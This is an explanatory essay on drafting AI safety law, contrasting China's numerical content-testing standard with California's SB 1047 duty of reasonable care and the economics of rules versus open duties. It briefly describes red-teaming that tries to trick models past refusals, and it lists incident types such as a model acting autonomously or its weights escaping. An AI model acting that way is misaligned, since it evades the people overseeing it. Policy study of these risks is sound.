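# Can AI safety law require reasonable care without prescribing methods?

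## Detailed rules and open duties of care

An AI safety law can specify the precautions a company must take, or it can set a level of care and let the company decide how to meet it. Two texts on testing AI models, one from China and one from California, show how much these approaches can differ.

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a Chinese national standard in force since November 2025, sets a numerical test for chatbots and similar services. The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of harmful output, draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and has people check the model's answers. At least 90 percent of the answers must contain none of the 31 kinds. The provider also draws at least 300 questions that the model should refuse, of which it must refuse at least 95 percent, and 300 that it should answer, of which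 it may refuse no more than 5 percent. A service that misses any of these thresholds is "non-compliant".

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (SB 1047, 2024), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, set no such numbers. It would have required the developer of a very large model to identify a testing procedure "that takes reasonable care to evaluate" whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. The developer would have had to decide, and defend, how many questions to ask and what score was good enough.

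The difference is in form rather than strictness. The Chinese list of 31 problems includes subversion, obscenity, discrimination and breach of copyright, but not cyberattacks or a model acting outside human control. The Chinese test also does not bind developers as a statute would. The State Administration for Market Regulation issued the text as a recommended standard, and the test procedure is in an appendix marked "for reference", although the 90 percent figure appears in the main text. Much of the standard's force comes from registration. According to ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer on the 2024 draft, the standard details the documents that developers must submit when they apply for a licence. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which translated the issued standard, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter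 parts are, given how fiercely Chinese AI firms compete.

### The companies and their tests

Laws against catastrophic AI risk mostly concern frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that train the most capable general-purpose models. "Most capable" is too vague for a statute, so legislators have used computing power and revenue instead. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the transparency bill that followed SB 1047, describes a frontier developer as one that trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting its affiliates.

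These companies run safety evaluations, which test whether a model can cause or assist severe harm, or whether its safeguards hold. In a simple evaluation, testers ask the model written questions, such as how to grow a dangerous pathogen, and specialists grade the answers. In a more demanding one, testers give the model software tools and an isolated computer network and see whether it can break into a machine. To check the safeguards, testers try to persuade or trick the model into complying with requests it would normally refuse. These results are much of the evidence a developer has before release about how dangerous its model is, so a duty to take care depends heavily on careful testing.

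A safety framework is the developer's own written plan for assessing and reducing severe risks. It connects the tests to decisions, typically by listing the levels of capability that would be dangerous, the evaluations that would show whether a model has reached them, and the protections that must then be in place before release. SB 1047 called this document a "safety and security protocol", and SB 53 calls it a "frontier AI framework".

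Some developers adopted evaluations and safeguards before any law required them to. Lawfare's *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* gives reasons not to rely on voluntary action alone. Some companies may test too little or fail to update their practices as their models advance, and in a competitive market one careless firm gives the others less reason to be careful.

### Four ways to write a safety requirement

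Regulators in other dangerous industries have faced the same drafting choice for decades. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter of a 2018 American study of high-hazard industries, sorts their requirements into four forms, according to whether they command an action or a result and whether they address one contributor to a problem or the whole problem. American car safety rules, for example, deal separately with lights, brakes and seat belts, each of which affects the toll of crashes. The fuel economy rules address the overall goal by setting an average for a manufacturer's whole fleet and leaving the weight and engine of each car to the manufacturer.

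A *detailed rule* requires a specific action against one source of risk, such as fitting a particular type of valve. The Chinese standard's reference appendix gives an AI example: a library of at least 10,000 keywords for spotting harmful content, which the provider updates at least once a week. An inspector can check compliance by counting the keywords and the updates.

A *performance target* fixes a measurable result for one part of the problem and leaves the method open. For example, a building code may require that everyone can get out within a set time. The 90 percent pass mark is also a performance target, since a provider may reach it by retraining the model on its failures, training it on annotated examples, or using some other technique.

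Under a *management-based rule*, a company must study its own risks, write a plan, follow it and review it. SB 53, for example, requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework describing how it sets its danger thresholds, applies protections and uses outside assessors. The developer chooses the thresholds itself, but it must comply with the framework and review it every year. Coglianese and Crum (2025) favour this form for AI in *Leashes, not guardrails*. They think it is unrealistic to expect a fixed legal barrier to work for AI the way a steel barrier beside a road can work for years without being moved.

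The National Academies committee considers it a mistake to call management-based rules "performance-based", as people often do because both kinds of rule leave firms some freedom. A management-based rule requires a firm to use a particular way of managing, which it may not replace with another, but doesn't set a level of safety that the firm must reach.

An *open duty* states an aim or a level of care for the whole problem without prescribing a method. American employers, for instance, must keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury. SB 1047's central duty was to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The National Academies framework classes both general duties and liability for accidents as commands about ends. This description fits a duty of reasonable care only loosely, because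 such a duty concerns conduct. Compliance depends on whether the developer took every precaution a sensible firm would have taken, not on whether a disaster followed.

Actual laws mix these forms. Besides its open duty, SB 1047 contained a detailed rule (report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours) and a management-based one (write a protocol, implement it and review it annually). The Chinese standard has many numerical requirements but also some open ones: a service for critical infrastructure or medical information needs protection "appropriate to the level of risk". The National Academies committee found the same mix in older industries, where regulators who require safety management systems tend to add specific rules for particular hazards. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) accordingly treats the choice for frontier AI as one of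 degree, which lawmakers can make separately for each requirement and revise later.

### Two meanings of "standard"

Lawyers and engineers use the word "standard" for nearly opposite things. To a lawyer, a standard is an open-ended norm such as "reasonable care", as opposed to a rule. Engineers use the word for a written specification, often full of figures, from a standards body, a government agency or an industry group. The Chinese text is a standard in the engineer's sense, but a lawyer would say it consists largely of rules. "Open duty" and "technical standard" are clearer names for the two.

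Regulation called "standards-based" usually relies on both open duties of care and detailed written standards. SB 1047 combined an open duty with an instruction to consider industry best practices and guidance from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology and "other reputable standard-setting organizations". Developers would not have had to follow those documents, but a court could have consulted them when deciding what reasonable care meant. Another California bill, on private bodies that would certify AI models, combined the two in a single clause. According to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, a certifying body's plan had to ensure that developers "exercise heightened care and comply with best practice-based standards".

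A third phrase, "standard of care", is the legal term for the level of precaution that a court or regulator treats as reasonable in a given case. An open duty leaves that level to be settled later, and a technical standard can help settle it.

### Negligence

Reasonable care is an old idea from negligence law, which lets people recover money from those whose carelessness injured them. It already applies to AI companies, at least in principle. *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an early version of the bill, cites section 1714(a) of the state's Civil Code as background. That section makes people responsible for injuries they cause by failing to use ordinary care. Neither the veto of SB 1047 nor the passage of SB 53 repealed it.

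A person suing in negligence must establish four elements. Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to attack a hospital's computers, and a patient dies because the equipment fails. The patient's family sues the model's developer.

- Duty: the developer owed people like the patient a duty to take care. Courts commonly ask, among other things, whether harm of this kind was foreseeable.
- Breach: the developer fell short of that duty, perhaps by releasing the model without testing its ability to attack computer systems.
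- Causation: the failure led to the death. The family must show that proper testing would probably have prevented it, and that the link is close enough for the law to count even though a criminal stood in between.
- Damage: someone suffered a loss that the law recognises, in this case a death.

For AI, causation may be the hardest of these to prove. The developer can argue that the attacker would have succeeded with another model or without one, and that a test would have found nothing even if someone had run it. A claim also requires damage. If the hospital's staff had stopped the attack in time, the patients would have had no injury to sue over, however careless the developer had been.

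### Enforcement before and after harm

A statute can remove that last obstacle. SB 1047 would have allowed the Attorney General to seek an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop, before a violation hurt anyone. It would also have allowed damages, as well as a fine if the violation amounted to an imminent threat to public safety. For a first offence, the fine could have been up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training. The bill would therefore have used the same duty as the basis for enforcement before harm and liability after it.

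Regulators can also act early by requiring a permit before an activity starts, or by sending inspectors and auditors while it goes on. Or they can wait for complaints and accidents and punish violators afterwards, hoping to deter future violations. This choice of timing is separate from the choice among the four forms. Before any worker gets hurt, an inspector can cite an employer under the open duty to remove recognised hazards, and a regulator may discover only after an explosion that a plant never fitted a valve that a detailed rule required.

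The prospect of liability can also change behaviour before any harm occurs. The National Academies chapter gives the example of the sign that cleaners put out on a wet floor, which the threat of a lawsuit can prompt without any rule specifying it. A frontier developer might likewise test more thoroughly if it expects to have to defend its testing in court and believes it could lose. For critical harms, the drawback is that the court rules only after the mass casualties have occurred.

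### From SB 1047 to the laws of 2026

California's Legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. He then convened an expert working group, which published its final report in June 2025. Scott Wiener, the senator behind both bills, wrote SB 53 to carry out the report's recommendations, and Newsom signed it that September. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 53's approach as "very light-touch". In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), lawmakers wrote that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care", but the act's requirements concern plans, disclosure and whistleblower protection. Further state laws on frontier AI followed in 2026.

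### What "work in practice" means

A duty of reasonable care works in practice if firms can tell what it requires, they take more care because of it, someone detects breaches, and its content keeps up with the technology. A law can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others.

In the weeks before a release, a firm's safety team has to decide whether its tests are enough to satisfy the law. Under China's rule, it can check its results against a pass mark, but a "reasonable care" standard requires it to make a judgment, perhaps with a lawyer's help. Schuett and colleagues accept this drawback and recommend that frontier AI regulation begin mainly with broad principles, but they explicitly assume that developers can handle the uncertainty.

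A law makes companies more careful only if it changes what they do, for example by leading them to run a test they would have skipped or to delay a release. Writing longer documents doesn't count as more care. Detailed rules can encourage box-ticking, as Schuett and colleagues warn, and an open duty can fail in a similar way if firms respond mainly by preparing documents for their legal defence. The number of disasters is a poor measure of care under either approach, because catastrophes are rare and a careless industry can go years without one.

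To detect a shortfall in care, someone outside the company must be able to see what it did and recognise where it fell short. A reviewer can easily spot a missing keyword library, but can recognise a weak evaluation only if they know what a strong one looks like. Schuett and colleagues therefore combine their principles with close oversight by regulators and third parties, and with an urgent effort to build regulators' expertise. They assume that regulators, even with limited knowledge, are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules for it.

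An open duty can become stricter without a new vote as the meaning of "reasonable" changes, but only if a court, regulator or standards body works out the new meaning and firms hear about it. Detailed rules can also provide for updates. Under the Chinese reference methods, providers refresh their question banks at least once a month, although the list of 31 problems and the 90 percent mark stay the same until officials revise them.

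## How a reasonable-care law for AI is written

The California Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 30 to 9, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. The final text shows, clause by clause, how drafters can combine an open-ended duty of care with fixed procedures.

The text applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, using computing power that costs more than $100 million. It also applies to anyone who fine-tunes such a model (trains it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. The main duties are all in section 22603, in roughly the order a developer would meet them.

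### Before training

The first duties, in section 22603(a), begin before the first training run, when there is no model to test. The developer must protect its systems against intruders, build the ability to shut the model down promptly, and write and implement a safety and security protocol. It must publish the protocol, with redactions to protect secrets and public safety, and give the Attorney General the full version on request. Senior staff must be responsible for compliance, and the developer must review the protocol every year.

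An inspector could check that each of these things exists, though the developer mostly decides what they contain. The cybersecurity must be "reasonable" and suited to the risks, including attacks by skilled and well-funded adversaries, but the bill doesn't specify a security certification or technique. A full shutdown means stopping the training and every copy the developer controls. The developer chooses the shutdown mechanism and describes in the protocol the conditions for using it, taking into account that a sudden shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

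The protocol must specify protections that, if they worked, would satisfy the developer's duty to take reasonable care. It must also identify a testing procedure and explain how that procedure accounts for later changes to the model, such as someone removing its safeguards or connecting it to new tools. The bill doesn't name a test or a score, but it requires the protocol to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer followed them.

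In effect, the developer has to turn the open duty into detailed rules of its own. An outsider could then check fairly easily whether the company had obeyed those rules, but whether they were good enough would depend on what counts as "reasonable care" under the bill. A catch-all clause, 22603(a)(8), also requires the developer to take reasonable care to implement "other appropriate measures", so it could not treat its own list as complete.

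### Before release

Section 22603(b) applies once the model exists. The developer must assess whether the model is reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and must record its tests and results in enough detail for others to replicate them. It must also take reasonable care to put safeguards against critical harm in place and to make the model's actions traceable to the model. The developer can choose which tests, safeguards and tracing methods to use.

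These steps come before any use "not exclusively related to" training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance, so they apply to more than public release. For example, a company that wanted to use an unreleased model to write its commercial software would have to complete the assessment first.

Section 22603(c) then prohibits a developer from using or releasing a model if there is an unreasonable risk that it will cause or materially enable a critical harm. This prohibition depends on how dangerous the model is and does not contain the words "reasonable care". A developer could therefore run every sensible test, miss a danger and still break the law, unless a court read a requirement of fault into the clause.

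The bill doesn't define an unreasonable risk. It gives no probability threshold and doesn't specify whether a model's benefits can justify some danger. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide sympathetic to the bill, explains the term as a risk that a reasonable person would not find reasonable, which gives a safety team little help in deciding whether to release a model.

The definition of critical harm does more to narrow the question. It excludes harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm to which the developer's work made no material contribution. According to the same summary, judges would often ask whether the attacker could have done the damage anyway. A developer's tests would therefore need to measure what the model adds. Explaining something dangerous that is already in public libraries would not by itself count against a model.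 The August 2024 amendments limited the exclusion to information that ordinary people can reasonably find, so a model that pieced together how to make a weapon from obscure virology papers would still be covered.

### After release

From January 2026, the developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with all of section 22603, including the duty of reasonable care, and to publish a redacted version of the report. The bill requires the report to cover the steps the developer took, any violations found, and the state of its internal controls. Audits must follow "best practices for auditors", with binding state regulations due by January 2027. Auditors would therefore have had to judge whether the developer's care was reasonable, possibly for a year before official audit rules existed.

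The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, must also sign a statement of compliance within 30 days of the model's first release and then annually. The statement must describe the harms the model might cause and assess the risk that following the protocol will not be enough to prevent them, so an executive could not simply certify that the company had followed the protocol.

The 72-hour rule on reporting incidents is the most rigid clause in the section, though even this one requires some judgement. An incident counts only if it "demonstrably increases the risk" of a critical harm in one of four ways:

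- the model acts on its own rather than at a user's request
- someone steals, leaks or misuses the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), or they escape
- critical technical or administrative controls fail
- someone uses the model without authority to cause or materially enable a critical harm

The clock starts when the developer learns of the incident, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has happened.

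### The four considerations

If a dispute reached court, section 22606(b) would tell the judge what to look at in deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care:

1. the quality of the developer's safety and security protocol
2. how faithfully the developer implemented and followed it
3. how the protocol, on paper and in practice, measured up against those of companies with similarly capable models
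4. how thoroughly the developer investigated, recorded, assessed and managed the risks of critical harm

All four factors are "relevant but not conclusive". A company that followed a weak protocol exactly would do well on the second factor and badly on the first. The third compares the company with the rest of the industry. A company that lagged behind would do worse on this factor as its competitors improved, but a careless company would get some protection if its competitors were all equally careless. How much protection would depend on how courts treat industry custom generally.

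The bill contains no safe harbour, a provision that shields a firm from liability if it meets stated conditions, so following official guidance would not guarantee a developer protection. Section 22603(i) requires developers only to "consider" industry best practices and guidance from federal and state bodies. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have issued guidance every year, including "more specific components" of the statutory duties. A developer could read that guidance, reject it and still comply with 22603(i), but it would need a good explanation if a court asked why its care was still reasonable.

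### Penalties and court orders

Only the Attorney General could have sued developers under the bill for breaching these duties. A fine would have been available only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Fines were capped at 10 percent of training compute costs for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or roughly $10 million and $30 million for a model that just crossed the $100 million threshold. The Attorney General could also have recovered damages, including punitive damages, and the bill would have voided any contract that shifted a developer's liability onto its customers.

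A company that failed to publish its protocol, but hurt nobody and created no imminent danger, would not have faced a fine. It could still have faced an injunction, because the clause on injunctions did not require harm. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) is wrong to say that the Attorney General could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had occurred. That is roughly true of fines but not of injunctions. Injunctions would have been limited in practice, though, because California courts grant them only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, as Nathan Calvin noted in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Calvin was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors.

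### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

The bill changed substantially between March and August 2024, and much of the argument over it was about wording that lawmakers had already replaced or soon would.

| Version | What the developer had to establish | Exemption for safe models | Guidance and best practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 March | It could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | "Positive safety determination" | Implement all of it |
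| 5 June | "Reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability | "Limited duty exemption" | Implement all of it |
| July | Reasonable assurance against an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None | Consider it |
| Final text | Reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None | Consider it |

A "hazardous capability" was the ability to help someone cause one of the listed catastrophes in a way that would be significantly harder without the model. It counted even if it emerged only after outside experts had modified the model. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the March version, a developer also had to rule out that the model might come close to having such a capability. Developers who could do so were exempt from most of the duties, and the rest could still train their models under safeguards.

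The March version also gave developers much less choice of method than the final one. It required them to implement all "covered guidance", which included federal and state guidance, industry best practices, relevant technical standards, and practices commonly recognised by experts in universities and non-profits. Taken literally, this requirement would have made a large and possibly inconsistent body of advice binding.

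In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection dropped the exemption, partly because developers would have had to judge a model before it existed. The committee also amended the bill to explicitly prohibit releasing a dangerous model. Under earlier drafts, developers had to "refrain" from releasing one, and the committee worried that this might only require them to try their best not to.

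The amendments of 15 August replaced "assurance" with "reasonable care". Calvin said the reason was that models can behave in unexpected ways and nobody can foresee every harm. The change shifted the test from how confident someone can be about the model to what the developer did. Suppose a company uses the best tests available to find out whether its model could help make a biological weapon, and the results are inconclusive. Under the July wording, the company would have trouble complying, because inconclusive results provide no assurance. Under the final wording, it could argue that it had done what a sensible developer would do. It would still have to defend releasing a model whose risk it could not rule out, and the ban in section 22603(c) would still apply.

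Brookings expected the change of phrase to make the law less rigorous but more legally certain, because the older phrase probably demanded more safety and the newer one has centuries of case law behind it. That seems right about the main duty, but the final bill kept a ban on unreasonable risk, so it gave up less rigour than the change suggests.

### Anthropic's case against enforcement before harm

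Many of the August changes followed a letter of 23 July in which Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if lawmakers amended it. Anthropic objected mainly that the state could decide what counted as an adequate protocol and sue for large penalties even if nobody had been hurt. It thought AI safety had no settled best practices to enforce, though this approach might suit a mature industry. As evidence, it said that its leaders had spent months drafting the company's safety framework, and that applying it to a first product launch still turned up many ambiguities.

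Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Companies would have to write and publish a protocol, but the state would not control its contents. Before any harm, the state could act only against a company that had no protocol, failed to implement it, lied about it or posed an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, a developer would share liability if its protocol had fallen short of best practices in a way that materially contributed to the harm, even if a criminal had directly caused it. The letter distinguished AI models from laptops because a developer can in principle train a model to refuse to help a terrorist plan an attack, while a laptop maker can't stop a terrorist from planning one on its machine.

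The weakness of this plan is that, unless danger is already imminent, courts never judge the quality of a protocol until people have died or the damage is enormous. Anthropic acknowledged this when it said that sceptics of catastrophic risk could choose to take no precautions "at their own peril", though much of the peril would fall on other people.

Lawmakers accepted some of Anthropic's proposed changes. They abolished the proposed Frontier Model Division, a new state agency, and moved its most important tasks to the existing Government Operations Agency. They tied fines to harm or imminent danger and made the quality of a developer's protocol a factor in judging reasonable care. They kept the 72-hour deadline, which Anthropic wanted to extend to 15 days, and the requirement that cloud computing companies check the identity of large customers.

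The amendments loosened the limit on injunctions, however. According to committee analyses, the March and June versions allowed injunctions only in response to harm or imminent danger, but set no such limit on fines. The final text applied the condition to fines and removed it from injunctions. In a second letter, dated 21 August, Anthropic (2024) called the injunction power "a vector for overreach", though a narrower one than before. It also worried that auditors would have to assess compliance with language as loose as "reasonable care". It nevertheless now believed that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain.

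### Light-touch, vague or impossible?

Calvin wrote that the bill had been light-touch "from its earliest stages". According to the more precise section-by-section summary, developers were free to decide how to implement their protocols, and the bill prescribed no particular way to secure a model or shut it down. That is accurate for the final text but not for the versions of March and early June, which required developers to implement all covered guidance. A law can also be light on methods and still be fairly demanding about process. An annual audit, signed statements, published protocols and replicable test records would have taken real work, though Anthropic, which would have had to do it, thought the burden probably feasible.

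Some critics claimed that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no possible use of a model could lead to catastrophe. Brookings found the claim among several opponents, including a group of Caltech researchers who called such confidence "virtually impossible". When they wrote their letter, the bill required reasonable assurance, which the California Legislature's text of 5 June had defined as less than "full certainty or practical certainty". The critics had a better case under the March wording, because even reasonably excluding the possibility of a capability is close to proving a negative, but no version of the claim was defensible by late August.

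The Assembly committee quoted a sharper objection to the June text from the California Chamber of Commerce. The Chamber argued that a developer had to judge a model safe before training it but could not do so without training it, so the bill "illogically prevents" anyone from training frontier models. The point about judging safety before training was a fair criticism of the exemption, and the committee agreed with it. But the bill did not prevent training, because the exemption was optional and a developer without one could train under the bill's other requirements.

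The complaint about vagueness is better founded. In July, Anthropic described the planned agency's mandate as "broad yet vague" and feared that its demands would depend on its opinions or political agenda. Removing the agency from the bill addressed much of that concern but did not explain what makes a risk unreasonable. A letter that the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published on 19 August said the amendments added "flexibility and clarity" but that the bill's underlying construction still had substantial problems.

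Other critics thought the amendments had gone too far. A commentary in Tech Policy Press argued that lobbying had turned "a watchdog into a lapdog". It praised the original bill for establishing a duty of care in the AI industry and creating an agency to enforce it. The amendments weakened the duty and eliminated the agency.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In the veto message he sent to the Senate on 29 September, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's scope. He did not object to the phrase "reasonable care" or to the freedom it left developers. He wrote that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and applied "stringent standards to even the most basic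 functions" of a large system.

The text supports the first objection. The Government Operations Agency could have updated the computing threshold every year from 2027, but not the $100 million cost threshold, so a cheap and dangerous model would have stayed outside the law until the Legislature acted. The second objection is partly right. The paperwork applied to every covered model, whatever its use, but the amount of care required would have varied, since the duty concerned unreasonable risks of critical harm and the cybersecurity had to match the risk. A large model that could do no serious damage would have needed a protocol and an audit, but few safeguards.

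Newsom also wanted any framework to adapt as the technology changed and to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Adaptability is an odd reason to reject a law that left its methods open and provided for annual guidance. The call for evidence raises a real difficulty, because a duty to test carefully is only as good as the tests. But Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted". The veto is therefore weak evidence about whether a duty of reasonable care would have worked.

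### Other ways to word the duty

Colorado had already passed a law requiring reasonable care to prevent a different harm, algorithmic discrimination. Its AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, covers systems that play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. As passed, it required both developers and the businesses using these systems to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of such discrimination.

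Colorado's act gave companies a rebuttable presumption, which SB 1047 did not. A company that met the act's listed requirements, such as documentation for developers and impact assessments for businesses using a system, would be presumed to have taken reasonable care unless the state proved otherwise. This makes an open-ended duty more predictable, but it also encourages companies to focus on meeting the listed requirements. In August 2025, before the duty could take effect, legislators postponed it from February to June 2026 to allow more time to reconsider the act.

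New York's RAISE Act, as the state legislature first passed it in June 2025, used SB 1047's "unreasonable risk" standard but not its "reasonable care" standard. It required large developers to implement appropriate safeguards and banned them from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The act defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and the amendments replaced the ban with requirements close to those of California's SB 53.

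Proposals in Congress have shifted the duty of care towards protecting chatbot users. The AI LEAD Act, introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley in September 2025, would make developers liable for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care in designing an AI product or warning about its dangers. The harm can be psychological as well as physical. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of a federal AI law, published in March 2026, would require chatbot developers to prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users.

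These proposals use much the same wording as SB 1047, but here it is easier to apply because injuries to individual users can happen often enough for courts to compare cases and work out what a careful chatbot company does. A court applying SB 1047 to its first catastrophe would have had no earlier one to compare it with.

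## When an open duty works better than a detailed rule

Courts need cases to work out what an open duty means. But if the same question keeps coming up, lawmakers may do better to answer it once, in a detailed rule. The legal economist Louis Kaplow compared the costs of the two approaches in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992).

### The costs of writing and applying a law

Lawmakers must find out what firms should do before they can write a detailed rule. Under an open duty, each firm has to work out what reasonable care requires, usually with paid advice, and an auditor, regulator or court may have to repeat the work when it judges the firm. So a rule costs more to write, but an open duty costs more each time someone applies it. This is a reason to use rules for situations that arise often and open duties for those that are rare or differ greatly from one case to the next.

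Suppose, for illustration, that a detailed rule for testing frontier models would cost $20 million to write. An open duty would cost almost nothing to write but would add $1 million in legal and expert fees to each assessment of a developer. If auditors assess ten developers twice a year, the detailed rule saves $20 million a year in fees, so it breaks even after one year. If it is obsolete after six months, it has saved only $10 million. If it lasts three years, it saves $60 million.

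The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If officials had to rewrite the rule every six months at full cost, three years of rules would cost $120 million, twice as much as the open duty. If each version after the first cost only $8 million, the two approaches would cost the same. The open duty might also get cheaper, because later firms could follow early decisions. If the extra cost fell to $250,000 per assessment, three years of assessments would add $15 million, and even a rule that lasted all three years would cost more than it saved.

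An open duty is also easier to justify for frontier developers than for AI users generally, because fewer firms would need advice about it. Frontier laws cover a few companies, while a law like Colorado's on algorithmic discrimination covers every business that uses an AI system for certain decisions. If 10,000 businesses each spent $10,000 a year on advice about an open duty, the total would be $100 million.

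Kaplow separates the question of when a law's content is decided from the question of how detailed it is. A rule can be as simple as a speed limit or as elaborate as China's list of 31 kinds of harmful output. Someone who finds a rule too crude could therefore ask for a more detailed rule instead of an open duty. For frontier AI, though, the main difficulty is that lawmakers don't yet know what detail to add.

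The example also leaves out the harm that bad rules can do. If an outdated rule raised the annual chance of a $10 billion disaster by one percentage point, its expected cost would be $100 million a year, far more than the $20 million it cost to write. An open duty that leads firms to take too little care can do the same kind of harm. Rules have an advantage here, according to Kaplow's analysis, because firms can find out more cheaply what a rule requires and are therefore more likely to act on it.

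### Care when the line is uncertain

Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission, modelled what a profit-maximising firm does when it can't tell in advance where a court will draw the line. Their model is about how much risk a firm takes, but it can be restated in terms of care. The firm chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise:

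x + L(x) × p(x) × D

Here L(x) is the chance that a court would find a level of care x inadequate, p(x) is the chance of harm, and D is the damages. Spending more on care reduces both the chance of harm and the chance that the firm will have to pay for it.

The table gives an invented example with damages of $1 billion. Society's cost is the spending on care plus the expected harm. The last three columns give the firm's expected cost under different courts, with the chance of liability in brackets.

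| Spending on care | Chance of harm | Society's cost | Line known to be $20m | Fairly predictable courts | Erratic courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | 5% | $60m | $60m (100%) | $57.5m (95%) | $25m (30%) |
| $20m | 3% | $50m | $20m (0%) | $35m (50%) | $27.5m (25%) |
| $30m | 2.5% | $55m | $30m (0%) | $31.25m (5%) | $35m (20%) |

Society does best if the firm spends $20 million on care. If the firm knows the law requires that amount, it will spend exactly that. If it has to predict what courts will require, and they are fairly predictable, it spends $30 million, because the extra $10 million almost eliminates its risk of a $1 billion judgment. This is too much, even though courts are as likely to accept $20 million as to demand more. If courts are erratic, the firm spends only $10 million, because courts usually excuse that level of care and occasionally condemn even the most careful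 developer, so spending more does little to reduce its chance of being held liable.

Calfee and Craswell's general condition explains both results. Starting from the level of care that is best for society, a firm will want to spend more if:

(fall in L per extra dollar of care) × p(x) × D > 1 − L(x)

The left side is the firm's gain from making liability less likely. The right side is the chance of escaping liability, which weakens the firm's reason to prevent harm. At $20 million of care in the table, expected harm is $30 million. With fairly predictable courts, each extra million dollars of care cuts the chance of liability by about 4.5 percentage points, so the left side is 1.35 and the right side is 0.5. With erratic courts, the left side is 0.15 and the right side is 0.75.

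Courts could correct these incentives by adjusting damages. Traditionally, the recommendation is to divide damages by the probability of liability, so that a firm with a one-in-four chance of being held liable pays four times the harm if it is. Calfee and Craswell show that this is often too much when extra care also improves the firm's chances in court. In the erratic case, doubling damages is enough to make $20 million the cheapest choice. At four times the harm, the firm would find $30 million just as attractive. In the predictable case, courts would need to reduce damages, and halving them would work.

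How courts measure damages also matters. The table assumes that a firm found careless pays for the whole loss. If it paid only for the extra harm caused by its lack of care, it would have much less reason to overspend. A firm that spent $20 million on care when the court required $30 million would be liable for only $5 million of extra expected harm, so it would not spend another $10 million to avoid it. Calfee and Craswell find that, in their model, firms never take too much care under this method, though they may take too little.

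For critical harms from AI, too little care seems a greater danger than too much. Victims may have trouble proving that poor testing caused an attack, which lowers the chance of liability at every level of care. A developer worth $1 billion also can't pay for a $20 billion catastrophe, so it has a financial reason to ignore losses above $1 billion. Fines of the size in SB 1047 would add little incentive to take care. If a firm spending $10 million on care faced fairly predictable courts and a $10 million fine payable only after harm, its expected fine would be less than $500,000. Inspections and audits before harm could help more, because the chance of a sanction would then depend more on what the developer had done.

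Uncertainty also costs firms money even if it doesn't change their behaviour. Baker and Raskolnikov's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* notes that a firm gains nothing by greatly exceeding the legal requirement, but may suffer more if it falls far short. This helps explain why large, well-advised companies lobby for clearer rules and accept less favourable ones in return. But the paper also finds that legal uncertainty can benefit firms that are indifferent to risk, if they act only after a cautious regulator has approved their plans. A developer might therefore tolerate a vague duty much more easily if it could get a binding answer before release.

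### The case for detailed rules

Clear rules let a safety team plan. If the law requires a particular test, the team can book the laboratory, hire the specialists and set a release date. A company can also justify long-term investments in safety more easily if it knows they will count toward compliance.

Rules are also cheaper to enforce, because checking whether a report arrived on time doesn't require scarce expertise. Schuett and colleagues note that rules treat all companies the same, at least formally, while principles give officials more room for arbitrary decisions. Principles can also let officials treat a company with a good record more leniently, which may be sensible but would give a new competitor reason to complain.

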